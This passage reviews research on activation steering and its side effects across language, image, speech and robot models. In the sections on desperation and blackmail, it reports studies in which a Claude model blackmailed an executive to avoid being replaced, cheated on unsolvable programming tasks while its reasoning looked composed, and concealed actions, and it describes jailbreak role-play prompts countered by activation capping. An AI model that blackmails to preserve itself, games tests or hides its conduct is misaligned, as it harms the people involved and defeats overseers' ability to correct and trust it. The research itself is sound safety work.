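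In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added each of 300 dictionary directions per model at the last token of many texts and recorded how the output scores of four language models changed. The paper measures a direction's stability as the average cosine, ignoring sign, between the change in one text and the average change. This would be 1 if a direction always had the same effect. For the directions tested on new texts, the group averages were 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M and 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 small, but only about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the two larger models, the same direction changed the output quite differently from text to text. Rounding errors could explain part of this inconsistency because the changes were small, averaging only about 0.04 per vocabulary entry's score in Llama.

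Duan also measured side effects by counting how many features in a later layer moved, relative to the size of the change in the output. He then tried to predict which directions would have the fewest side effects, using properties that take little computation, such as how close a direction lies to its neighbours in the dictionary and how directly it feeds into the output scores. In Llama, the directions he predicted to have few side effects moved 26% fewer later features on this measure than those he predicted to have many. The difference was 13% in GPT-2 and 4% in Gemma, and there was no reliable difference in Pythia.

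If overlap in the steered layer causes the spread, directions with close neighbours should disturb more features. In GPT-2, this crowding was the best single predictor of how many later features changed, with a correlation of 0.47. In Llama, the best predictor was the size of the direct effect on the output scores, with a correlation of 0.46. Overlap therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but not the main part in every model.

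Crowding can even make steering look better. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest strength at which a dictionary direction raised the rate of a target behaviour by 10 percentage points. Directions with closer neighbours tended to need less strength, and the correlation was as strong as −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that cross-talk with neighbours serving the same behaviour adds to the effect, but they didn't test this explanation, and they left side effects for later work.

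An engineer who picks the directions that respond most easily may therefore be picking those that disturb the most features. But a direction that needs less strength also disturbs its neighbours less. Finding out which effect is larger would require comparing side effects at equal changes in the target behaviour, which neither Duan nor Khan and colleagues did.

### Changing direction but not length

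Rotation did nearly as well as COAST, which raises the question of what rotation itself contributes. The usual argument for rotation is that a hidden state's direction encodes concepts, so steering has no reason to change its length, and that an unusual length could disrupt later layers. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, by Aparin and Gaintseva, examined both parts in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

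Probes trained to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did almost as well when given only the direction of the hidden state as when given the whole state. When given only the state's length, they did barely better than chance. So the first part of the argument holds for these concepts.

To test the second part, they steered every state to a chosen cosine $\gamma$ with the steering direction, either by adding just enough of the vector or by rotating. Both methods give states that point the same way and differ only in length. If a state of length 1 starts at right angles to the steering direction, addition leaves its original content intact but stretches the state to

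$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

Rotation keeps the hidden state's length at 1 but shrinks its original content to $\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, where $\gamma$ is the cosine between the steered state and the steering direction. Adding a vector to reach the same cosine stretches the state instead. At a cosine of 0.3, addition stretches it by only 5%. At 0.7, addition stretches it by 40%, while rotation shrinks the original content to 71% of its former size.

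Keeping the state's length fixed did not do much harm at moderate angles, and rotation achieved its best results on the target concepts with a cosine of just 0.5. At 0.7, however, rotation increased perplexity much more than addition did and reduced accuracy on exam questions more. The slight lengthening mentioned earlier, which reduced perplexity, was 20%, and it changed the target scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points. That was the largest stretch Aparin and Gaintseva tried, and at this angle it always gave the lowest perplexity, so a longer state might have done better.

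They suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for the rest of the text's content. This can't be the full explanation, because stretching a state enlarges all its components equally and the next block rescales its input, so the block receives the same vector whether or not the state is stretched. Length matters when the block adds its output to the state, because the same output changes a long state's direction less than a short one's. A longer state may be more stable because later layers' reactions to an unusual input affect it less.

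Nguyen and colleagues found rotation much safer than addition, which seems to conflict with this result. The number of steered layers could explain it. Aparin and Gaintseva steered one layer, three quarters of the way through the network. Nguyen and colleagues measured collateral damage across all layers, and if they also steered many of them, each addition would have made the hidden state longer.

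Controlling the length requires almost no computation, though it adds a second setting to tune. It limits the damage from a strong push without addressing any of the three sources of entanglement.

The strength of a given push also depends on the length of the hidden state vector, which Aparin and Gaintseva found varies considerably between texts, especially in Gemma models. One way to handle this is to choose the strength separately for each token.

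### Steering only where it is needed

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, leave a token alone if its state already shows the wanted trait. They train a linear classifier on 50 scenarios, each with one response that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The classifier supplies both a unit steering direction $\hat v$ and a threshold $m$. If a token's reading $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$ is at or above the threshold, nothing happens. If it is below, one version of the method moves the reading to a fixed target value, and another reflects it across the threshold:

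$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v.$$

With a threshold of 5 and $\alpha = 1$, a reading of 4.5 becomes 5.5, a reading of 1 becomes 9, and a reading of 6 stays the same. A constant push of 4 would change these readings to 8.5, 5 and 10, so the token with the lowest reading would only just reach the threshold, and the token already above it would be pushed just as far.

Researchers instructed Llama 3.3 70B to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress, and used steering to counteract the instruction. A judge model rated how strongly the text showed the trait and how coherent it was, each from 0 to 100.

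| | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instruction, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad instruction, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Constant push | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Push to a target value | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Reflection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

The constant push did about as well as the others on these scores, but it lowered results on all three general benchmarks. Reflection preserved those results best. In conversations of five to ten turns, the constant push also led to the most repetition and reflection to the least. Reflection also produced the smallest gains in honesty and compassion, so part of its advantage may be that it steers less.

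The benchmarks may also favour conditional methods. Most of their questions have nothing to do with honesty or compassion, so a method with a well-placed threshold rarely steers on them. A good score shows that the method leaves the model alone on unrelated text, which is valuable in practice, but not that it steers without side effects when it does intervene. A failure in Llama supports this reading. Neutral text tended to fall near or below the honesty threshold, so the version with a fixed target value steered it anyway, and the model's capabilities suffered. The same version didn't harm capabilities in the second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

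Steering only the response is another way to steer less, but in Llama it gave honesty scores of just 38 to 42. Steering the prompt as well gave scores of 62 to 77, so much of the effect probably comes from changing how the model processes the instruction to hide its mistakes.

Conditional steering therefore reduces how often entanglement can do harm but does not remove the entanglement, which fits the results of Siu and colleagues. The method adds little computation, but Herbster and colleagues still had to search for a good layer in each model. The classifier is also a probe, so if it has learned to detect something other than the trait, the method will steer the wrong tokens.

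The search for a layer and a strength can itself be automated. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) steers at every layer and learns how strongly to push from the current state:

$$h' = h + (w \cdot h + b)\,v.$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, separately for each layer and trait, and keeps the model and the direction $v$ fixed. This requires little data, but the training has its own settings to tune. The form is close to that of A-PSR, whose side effects were still larger than a prompt's, so a learned strength alone is unlikely to reduce side effects to the level of a prompt's.

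*GAPS* (2026) tests each coordinate of the hidden state separately to determine whether to push it. It models the coordinate's values as one bell curve for texts with an unwanted concept and another for texts without it, and pushes the coordinate only if its current value fits the first curve better. It also skips coordinates where the two curves overlap too much to be informative. The method requires no training, only the average and spread of each coordinate's values in the two sets of texts.

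The polite and blunt texts from earlier show how this can help. Their means were (5, 2) and (1, 1), and adding half of the vector (4, 1) moved the state (2, 3) to (4, 3.5). Suppose bluntness is the unwanted concept. The method then shifts only the first coordinate, which is closer to the blunt mean, and leaves the second, which is closer to the polite mean. The result is (4, 3), so the text becomes more polite without becoming longer. A blunt text with the state (2, 1) would still have both coordinates shifted, unless the method had excluded the second because the two groups overlap there.

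In this example each coordinate stands for one property, but in a model with superposition, a single coordinate contains parts of many features. Leaving some coordinates out changes the steering vector's direction, so it may overlap with features that the full vector would hardly have affected.

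## Studies of steering in large and deployed language models

Except for a few tests on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the experiments so far used models much smaller than the ones most people use. Evidence on larger models comes from laboratories that steer their own closed models and from groups that steer the largest open models they can run.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early quantitative test of steering on a commercial model. It tested 29 dictionary directions from a sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political ideology. The researchers added each direction at strengths from −20 to 20, then gave the model two knowledge tests, a benchmark for nine kinds of social bias, and questions about abortion and immigration.

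Knowledge scores stayed close to normal for all 29 directions at steering strengths between −5 and 5. Outside that range they fell steeply, and some settings made the model unusable. But steering had unexpected effects even within the range. Moving a direction labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The same move along an anti-abortion direction raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22. A direction for immigration itself changed the anti-immigration share by only 4 percentage points.

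The model may have learned the link between abortion and immigration. In American political writing, people who oppose abortion often want less immigration too, so a model pushed towards the first view may continue as a speaker who holds both. It is harder to explain why gender should affect age. Part of the problem is that the labels describe the texts in which a direction is active, and adding the direction may not produce more of what those texts discuss.

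Two directions did better. Steering toward considering multiple perspectives at strength 5 lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. Steering toward neutrality also lowered all nine kinds of bias, but may have slightly reduced accuracy.

Anthropic also ran a small comparison with prompts on the political questions and found that prompting had off-target effects of a similar size. In the SteerScope results, prompts had smaller side effects than steering, but the two studies used different tasks. The Claude study used multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each, so it would have missed subtle changes. Anthropic also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how the model understood the question.

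### Moving the push into training

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used smaller open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but it compares steering at two different times. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data that made them malicious, sycophantic or prone to inventing facts. Subtracting the trait's vector afterwards, while the model ran, reduced the trait but also lowered MMLU scores.

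Their alternative was to add the bad trait's vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a reading of 3 along the trait's direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce the 3. If the vector already supplies it, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the reading returns to 0 once the vector is removed. In the experiments, this kept the traits from developing and lowered MMLU scores little or not at all.

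A vector that mixes the trait with something else, such as formality, could still cause trouble. If the training examples are no more formal than usual, training will adjust the weights to cancel the extra formality. That correction remains after the vector is removed, so the finished model may be less formal than before. Such a change would barely affect MMLU scores. The method also loses much of steering's appeal, because it alters the weights and an operator can't adjust it from one request to the next.

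### Keeping a model in character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), a group that included researchers at Anthropic, tried a gentler intervention on three larger open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had the models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the hidden states for each character. They then subtracted the mean over all the characters from the mean state of the model answering as itself, which gave a direction from role-play towards the default assistant. Models moved away from the assistant end in conversations about emotional distress or their own consciousness, and stayed near it when helping with code.

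The intervention, activation capping, sets a floor $\tau$ on the reading along this axis. With $v$ scaled to length one,

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\; 0).$$

A floor of 5 raises a reading of 3 to 5 and leaves a reading of 7 unchanged. Using a floor this way is a form of conditional steering, applied at 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, so roughly three in ten attempts would still succeed. It did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

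This is one of the better results for selectivity in a large model, but it probably overstates the method's selectivity somewhat. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and floors, and chose the best one using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they used to report the result. They then tested that combination on several long conversations, where the capped models stopped encouraging delusions and social isolation.

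The floor is also close to the assistant's average reading, so it acts on more than rare departures. If readings in ordinary replies were spread evenly around that average, nearly half would fall below the floor and get a small push. Requests for a particular authorial voice are among the contexts where the cap acts most, and the four benchmarks barely cover them.

The axis combines several traits because of how it is built. When the group steered the base models Gemma and Llama along it, both described themselves as more agreeable and mentioned spiritual purposes less often. Gemma also described itself as less outgoing, and Llama as less creative and curious. An operator who steers along the axis only to reduce harmful replies may also get some of these changes.

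A follow-up on Qwen3 32B found that the normal range depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish down to 0.38 for Swahili, whereas two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.97. The model's default state lay above the English floor only in English, so in the other 30 languages a cap calibrated on English would push the model even during ordinary replies. The push would generally be largest in the languages with the least text on the web. The comparison covers only positions in hidden space, so it doesn't show how much the cap would change the replies.

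The English axis also worked in other languages. For prompts in nine languages, strong steering towards the assistant lowered the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%. At that strength, it made little difference whether the axis came from English or from the prompt's language. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant, the axis from the prompt's language raised the rate only about 2 percentage points more than the English one did.

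### Desperation and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports steering effects more consequential than a change of a few points on a benchmark. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, ran the stories back through the model, and extracted a vector for each emotion.

One test of these vectors placed the model in a fictional company, where it handled email. The messages revealed that another system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and the "calm" vector lowered it. In a second test, with programming tasks that had no honest solution, "desperate" made the model cheat more often and "calm"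 made it cheat less.

Other emotions had less regular effects. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Hewitt had to search for a vector whose effect changes with its strength, but the anger vector, which was derived from a set of stories, behaved this way without such a search. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail.

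Blackmail counts here as a side effect if the operator only wanted a more desperate tone. The model itself may also link desperation to blackmail, since people in fiction and in life do reckless things when they are desperate. The unsteered model provides some evidence for this link. In the programming test, its "desperate" reading rose after each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheating solution passed. An accidental overlap between directions would not explain that timing.

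Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes instead that the model represents its situation, such as having few options left, and that the situation drives both the cheating and the reading for desperation. Stories about desperate people mostly put them in bad situations, so a vector made from those stories would capture the situation as well as the emotion. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In that report, positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them, which seems to contradict the finding on desperation. A vector for perfectionism, which isn't an emotion, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia.

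Neither point is decisive. Desperation and paranoia are both unpleasant, but there is no reason to expect them to lead to the same behaviour, so one could encourage misconduct and the other caution. Peiris anticipates this reply and fairly objects that it makes the emotional account hard to refute. She also points out that steering towards desperation increased cheating without always making the text sound desperate. This counts somewhat against the emotional account, though training in a professional tone could hide the emotion without removing its other effects.

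The dispute is partly about contrast data that mixes despair with the predicament that causes it. Researchers could narrow the dispute by writing pairs of stories in which two characters face the same predicament and only one despairs. If a vector made from those pairs still increased blackmail, the emotion would account for part of the effect; otherwise, "desperate" would be the wrong name for the original vector. On both accounts, the model has learned to connect something in the vector with extreme measures, so removing the vector's overlap with other directions would not be enough to break the connection.

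Anthropic describes cases in which the steered model cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. For an operator, this is the more worrying result, because someone checking those replies for signs of overly strong steering would have found none.

A forum post, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, found a similar pattern in another model. Steering toward "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 67% to 80%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it to 13%. At twice the strength, steering toward "calm" eliminated blackmail and left most replies coherent, while random directions of the same strength reduced the output to nonsense. The effect therefore depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the model. The post tested only one scenario, and its author puts the chance that the effect is real at about 80%.

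### Does size make steering easier?

The best evidence that steering improves with size comes from a study published in *Science* in February 2026. The method appears in an earlier preprint by Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*. At each layer they train a non-linear predictor $f$ to recognise a concept from the hidden state, and compute how its prediction changes with each small change in that state. Averaging over the training examples gives the matrix

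$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

They use $M$ to retrain the predictor with more weight on the directions that matter, and repeat. The steering vector is the direction to which the final predictor is most sensitive, and they add one at every layer.

UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that researchers steered models such as Llama and DeepSeek with 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and places. Finding and applying a vector took less than a minute on one graphics processor. Newer and larger models were more steerable, which counts against the idea that steering works only on small models.

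It is much weaker evidence about selectivity. Suppose that one unit of steering strength moves the target by 1 and another behaviour by 0.5 in a small model, and by 2 and 1 in a large one. The large model is twice as easy to steer, but in both models the other behaviour moves half as much as the target. As with the easily steered dictionary directions that Khan and colleagues studied, only a comparison of side effects at equal changes in the target would show whether easier steering is also more selective. Ong and colleagues came closest to this across model sizes when they compared two Gemma models and found more side effects in the larger one.

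How steerable a model appears also depends on the method. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) shows that hundreds of concepts can seem impossible to steer, with replies unrelated to the concept, but become steerable after small changes in which tokens and layers are used to make the vector. Newer models could therefore appear more steerable partly because the method happens to suit them.

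Smaller models can also be steered with many concepts. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, steered three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters using 1,035 pairs of opposed concepts. At the best settings, the average score for concept, relevance and fluency was 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2. They also show that a vector can detect its concept well and still be noisy. Vectors made from eight stories on each side of a pair separated new stories well, but two vectors made from different stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. If each vector is the true direction plus independent noise, more than half of its squared length is noise. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine similarity rose above 0.9.

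*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steered models towards topics that conflicted with the user's request. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model tested, sometimes broke off mid-answer, wrote that something was wrong, and returned to the original question while the steering continued. Smaller Llama and Gemma models rarely did so. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, argues that such recovery will probably become more common as models improve, and that safety plans shouldn't rely on steering.

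The two findings are compatible, because a large model may respond readily to steering that fits the request and recover from steering that pulls it off topic. If so, steering would have a stronger average effect in larger models but be less predictable, because the same vector could work throughout one answer and fail halfway through another. Steering also still seems to reduce quality in larger models. In a benchmark on the 8-billion and 70-billion Llama models, *Mind the coherence gap* found that an automatic method for choosing dictionary directions lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still changed the target behaviour less than a plain prompt did.

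### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the work on Llama or Qwen, but outsiders can't repeat the Claude results because steering requires access to a model's hidden states, which Anthropic doesn't share. UC San Diego notes that the *Science* team could not try its method on closed models such as Claude. The blackmail experiment is even harder to repeat because it used a version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

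Outside researchers therefore can't add a random direction of the same strength to Claude, or score the steered model on the dozens of other behaviours that Ong and colleagues measured in small models. They also can't run the test that Peiris considers most informative, which is to take the emotion readings for two episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. This would show whether concealment registers on those readings at all. Anthropic studied both episodes but reported only readings from a sparse autoencoder and from a tool that describes hidden states in words. It may already have the emotion readings.

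Open models are an imperfect substitute for commercial ones. Lu and colleagues note that none of the three models they tested was a frontier model, that all three were dense (they use all their weights for every token), and that none was trained to reason step by step. Many commercial models reason at length before answering, so a steering push can spread through more text, but the model also has more chances to recover from it. Lu and colleagues also list making activation capping practical for production as an open problem.

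## Evidence from vision, speech and robot models

Researchers have also steered frozen models that describe or generate images, transcribe speech and control robots. These models compute hidden states much as language models do, so engineers can alter those states in the same ways. The results are often easier to check than a chat reply because they involve plain facts, such as whether a photograph contains a dog.

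### Invented objects in image descriptions

A vision-language model turns an image into a sequence of vectors and processes them together with the tokens of the prompt. These models often mention objects that aren't in the picture. One remedy, VTI, compares the hidden states for intact images with those for damaged copies and adds the difference to the model's hidden states during generation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe 1,000 photographs with and without steering, and found that this vector also changes how the model writes (*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, 2026). MESA is their own method.

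| | Descriptions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Real objects mentioned | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| Nullu | 44.8% | 13.0% | 75.1% | 97.8 |
| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 |

VTI cut the share of descriptions with an invented object by 17%, but cut the share of mentioned objects that were invented by only 10%. Some of its apparent benefit therefore comes from shorter descriptions, which have fewer chances to go wrong. When Zhang and colleagues held the text fixed, VTI consistently narrowed the gap between the scores of the best ordinary token and the token that ends the text. Nullu, which removes a set of directions associated with invented objects, kept descriptions the same length but made the model use rare words more often.

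The likely cause is contaminated contrast data. Damaging an image at random makes the model less certain about many things at once, so the difference includes changes in writing as well as in what the model sees. MESA replaces the random damage with a small learned disturbance $\delta$ of the image vectors. If $p_\delta$ is the model's next-token distribution with the disturbance, $p_k$ its distribution for the $k$-th kind of damaged image and $p_0$ its distribution for the intact image, training minimises

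$$\sum_k w_k\,\text{KL}(p_\delta, p_k) + \text{KL}(p_\delta, p_0).$$

The first term makes the disturbance resemble the damage. The second excludes the few most likely tokens, where invented objects tend to appear, and keeps the other probabilities steady. The steering vector is the main direction along which the disturbance moves the hidden states.

MESA clearly did better than VTI, but it may not have isolated hallucination. When Zhang and colleagues trained the disturbance with only the second term, which doesn't train it to imitate a damaged image, the vector still lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object to 41.6%, about as low as with VTI. MESA also shortened descriptions by 9 to 10% when the model sampled its words instead of always choosing the most likely one.

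In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the visual signal in a model. They ran the same correct descriptions through the model with and without the image, and took the difference between the average hidden states as a visual vector. Adding this raw vector helped at low strength, but results worsened above 0.5. At about 0.7, the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing, and this broken output received a nominally perfect score of zero for invented objects.

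They traced the collapse to language habits captured in the visual vector. To measure these habits, they subtracted the states for replies such as "I don't see any image here" from the states for descriptions invented without an image. In the deep layers, the resulting guessing vector pointed in a similar direction to the visual one. REVIS removes the shared part by projection, then steers at a single layer and only at tokens where the state's cosine similarity to the cleaned vector falls below a threshold.

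In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, REVIS lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 31% to 25%. However, that test used only 100 images, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented stayed at about 8%. Yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present provide better evidence, with average accuracy rising from 88.2% to 90.0%. REVIS also raised scores on MM-Vet, a broad test of visual reasoning, from 70.2 to 72.2, whereas VTI lowered them to 56.4.

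The projection worked less cleanly in LLaVA-1.5. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 54% to 30%, but the MM-Vet score also fell, from 35.9 to 33.5. Without the threshold, the model collapsed into repetition even with the cleaned vector, so the overlap with guessing can't have been the only problem. As with Hewitt's vectors, changing only the strength produced a different behaviour. In one example, a strength of 1.1 added correct details about a girl's tennis racket and shirt, while 1.5 produced only the text "image.jpg". Wu and colleagues speculate that the vector partly represents the idea of an image.

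### Removing concepts from generated images

Image generators such as Flux.1 turn random noise into a picture over several steps, using hidden states for both the prompt and the image. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) removes a concept by subtracting its direction from the prompt's states. It builds the direction from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style".

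The strength depends on the prompt:

$$\alpha = \gamma\,c\,\eta, \qquad \eta \approx \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed base strength, and $c$ is the cosine between the embeddings of the prompt and the concept, with negative values set to zero and large ones capped. A classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the concept is present from the hidden states. When $p$ is 50%, the factor $\eta$ is 1. At 90% it is 9, and it is capped at 20. If the prompt is unrelated to the concept, $c$ is zero and so is this push.

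In one test, the group removed Snoopy and checked five other subjects: Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators. A score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 28.0 to 15.0 for Snoopy and by at most 1.1 for the others. The cosine $c$ reached its cap on every Snoopy prompt and was zero on 47% of the other prompts.

The other pictures still changed. FID, a statistical distance between sets of images, was 54 to 76 between the original and steered versions of the five subjects. In a separate comparison without the cosine gate, FID was 41 to 62 at a strength that removed Snoopy almost as well. Harmless changes also raise FID, but these figures provide no evidence that the gate protects neighbouring concepts when there is one target. Konovalova and colleagues call the gate optional in that case.

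They consider gating essential when removing several concepts at once, because each vector can then switch off on prompts unrelated to its concept. They tested the sum of gated vectors for seven kinds of inappropriate content, including violence and hate, on two versions of Flux.1. On prompts likely to produce such content, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 40.6% to 14.0% in the faster version and from 38.4% to 15.4% in the slower one.

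On ordinary captions, removing nudity alone lowered the match between prompt and picture by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Removing all seven concepts lowered it by 0.8 points in the faster version and 2.3 in the slower one, although FID against real photographs improved slightly. The gates therefore don't prevent all interference, and these figures don't measure how much there would be without them.

### Robots and soft projection

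A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and a component called the action expert turns the model's internal representation of the scene into movements. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steer the action expert. Their method is unrelated to the one, also called COAST, that Nguyen and colleagues developed for language models.

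It uses a conceptor, a matrix that acts as a soft projection onto a subspace. An ordinary projection keeps a direction whole or removes it. A conceptor keeps more of a direction the more the hidden states vary along it. If $R$ is the covariance matrix of a set of states and $a$ is a setting called the aperture, the conceptor is

$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2}I)^{-1},$$

which multiplies a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda + a^{-2})$. With $a = 1$, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9%.

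The group fits one conceptor, $C_+$, to states from successful attempts at a task and another, $C_-$, to states from failures. They combine the two to favour directions that matter in successes but not in failures:

$$C_{\text{steer}} = \left(C_+^{-1} + (I - C_-)^{-1} - I\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the success conceptor keeps 90% of a direction. If the failure conceptor keeps 10% of it, the combination keeps 82%. If the failure conceptor also keeps 90%, the combination keeps only 10%. The steered state is then a blend,

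$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,C_{\text{steer}}h.$$

At a strength of 0.1, which often worked well, even an unwanted direction keeps at least 90% of its size.

The table gives average task success in simulation. The additive vector is the usual difference of means. LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. RoboCasa has shorter tasks in kitchens that vary from one attempt to the next. Diffusion Policy is a robot controller without a large language model.

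| Model and tasks | Unsteered | Additive vector | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 76% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 45% |

On a real robot, steering raised π0.5's success rate by 40 percentage points on average over three tasks, with 15 attempts at each. Miao and colleagues think conceptors beat the additive vector because the difference between success and failure occupies several dimensions, which a single direction can't capture. The size and direction of a conceptor's push also depend on the current state.

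There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these gains. For LIBERO-10, the group used a partly trained model because the finished one fails too rarely to supply examples of failure. The group may also have chosen settings on the same attempts that it reports, in which case luck would have inflated the results. It says it chose settings on 15 attempts per task and tested them on 30 new ones, but it describes the scores in some tables as the best over a search of settings. The conceptor scores for π0.5 and GR00T behind the table above are also all multiples of one fifteenth, which would be unlikely with 30 attempts. Luck is unlikely to explain everything, because a gate with random directions, also reported at its best setting, left GR00T at 58%.

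The study measured almost nothing besides task success. It doesn't report whether steered robots moved faster, pressed harder or came closer to knocking things over. The closest it came to testing side effects was applying one task's conceptor to another task. Many transfers helped, especially between tasks with similar failures, but the conceptor for opening a drawer lowered success at closing a fridge by 20 points. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because some reported transfer gains would push success above 100% if added to the main baselines.

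### Speech recognition

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes writes fluent sentences when the recording contains only noise. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, steered the part of the model that processes the audio. They compared a difference-of-means vector with changes to ten entries of a sparse autoencoder, both at the last layer of that part. These are the results for the large version:

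| | Unsteered | Raw vector | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise clips treated as speech | 86.9% | 82.4% | 29.0% |
| Word errors, clear English | 2.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Character errors, Chinese (FLEURS) | 9.3% | 5.6% | 42.9% |
| Character errors, Chinese (AISHELL-1) | 10.5% | 14.2% | 39.3% |

In English, steering with the autoencoder produced far more of the intended effect and caused less damage, but in Chinese it made the transcripts much worse. Part of the damage comes from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions. Even without steering, passing states through it increased errors in Chinese, probably because its training data contained no Chinese speech.

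The first row also depends on Whisper's own estimates of whether a clip contains speech and how confident it is in the transcript. Steering could improve that score by making the model less confident, even if it went on inventing sentences. In the small version, steering an early layer cut the share of noise clips treated as speech to 0.9%, but word errors on clear English rose to 124%. (The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.)

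### Why a checkable target helps, and where it doesn't

Entanglement matters less when the score covers most of what the operator wants. If steering makes a robot open the drawer more often, it matters little that it also altered features unrelated to drawers, because any change that spoiled the movement would lower the success rate. A chat assistant has no comparable score, since a reply can meet its target and still be wordier, more flattering or less careful than before. This difference may explain why the robot results look so good, and it makes steering a reasonable choice for a single task that people can test many times beforehand.

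Testing only the behavior that steering is meant to change can miss damage to the rest of the model. For example, a model that writes nothing invents no objects, and one that can't transcribe speech may still pass a test on noise. The four studies outside robotics caught such problems because they also measured side effects. Zhang and colleagues tracked length, word frequencies and the real objects mentioned, Wu and colleagues ran general tests of visual reasoning, and Konovalova and colleagues checked related subjects and ordinary captions. Aparin and colleagues measured transcription in two languages. If they had tested only English, their autoencoder would have appeared to solve most of the problem with few side effects.
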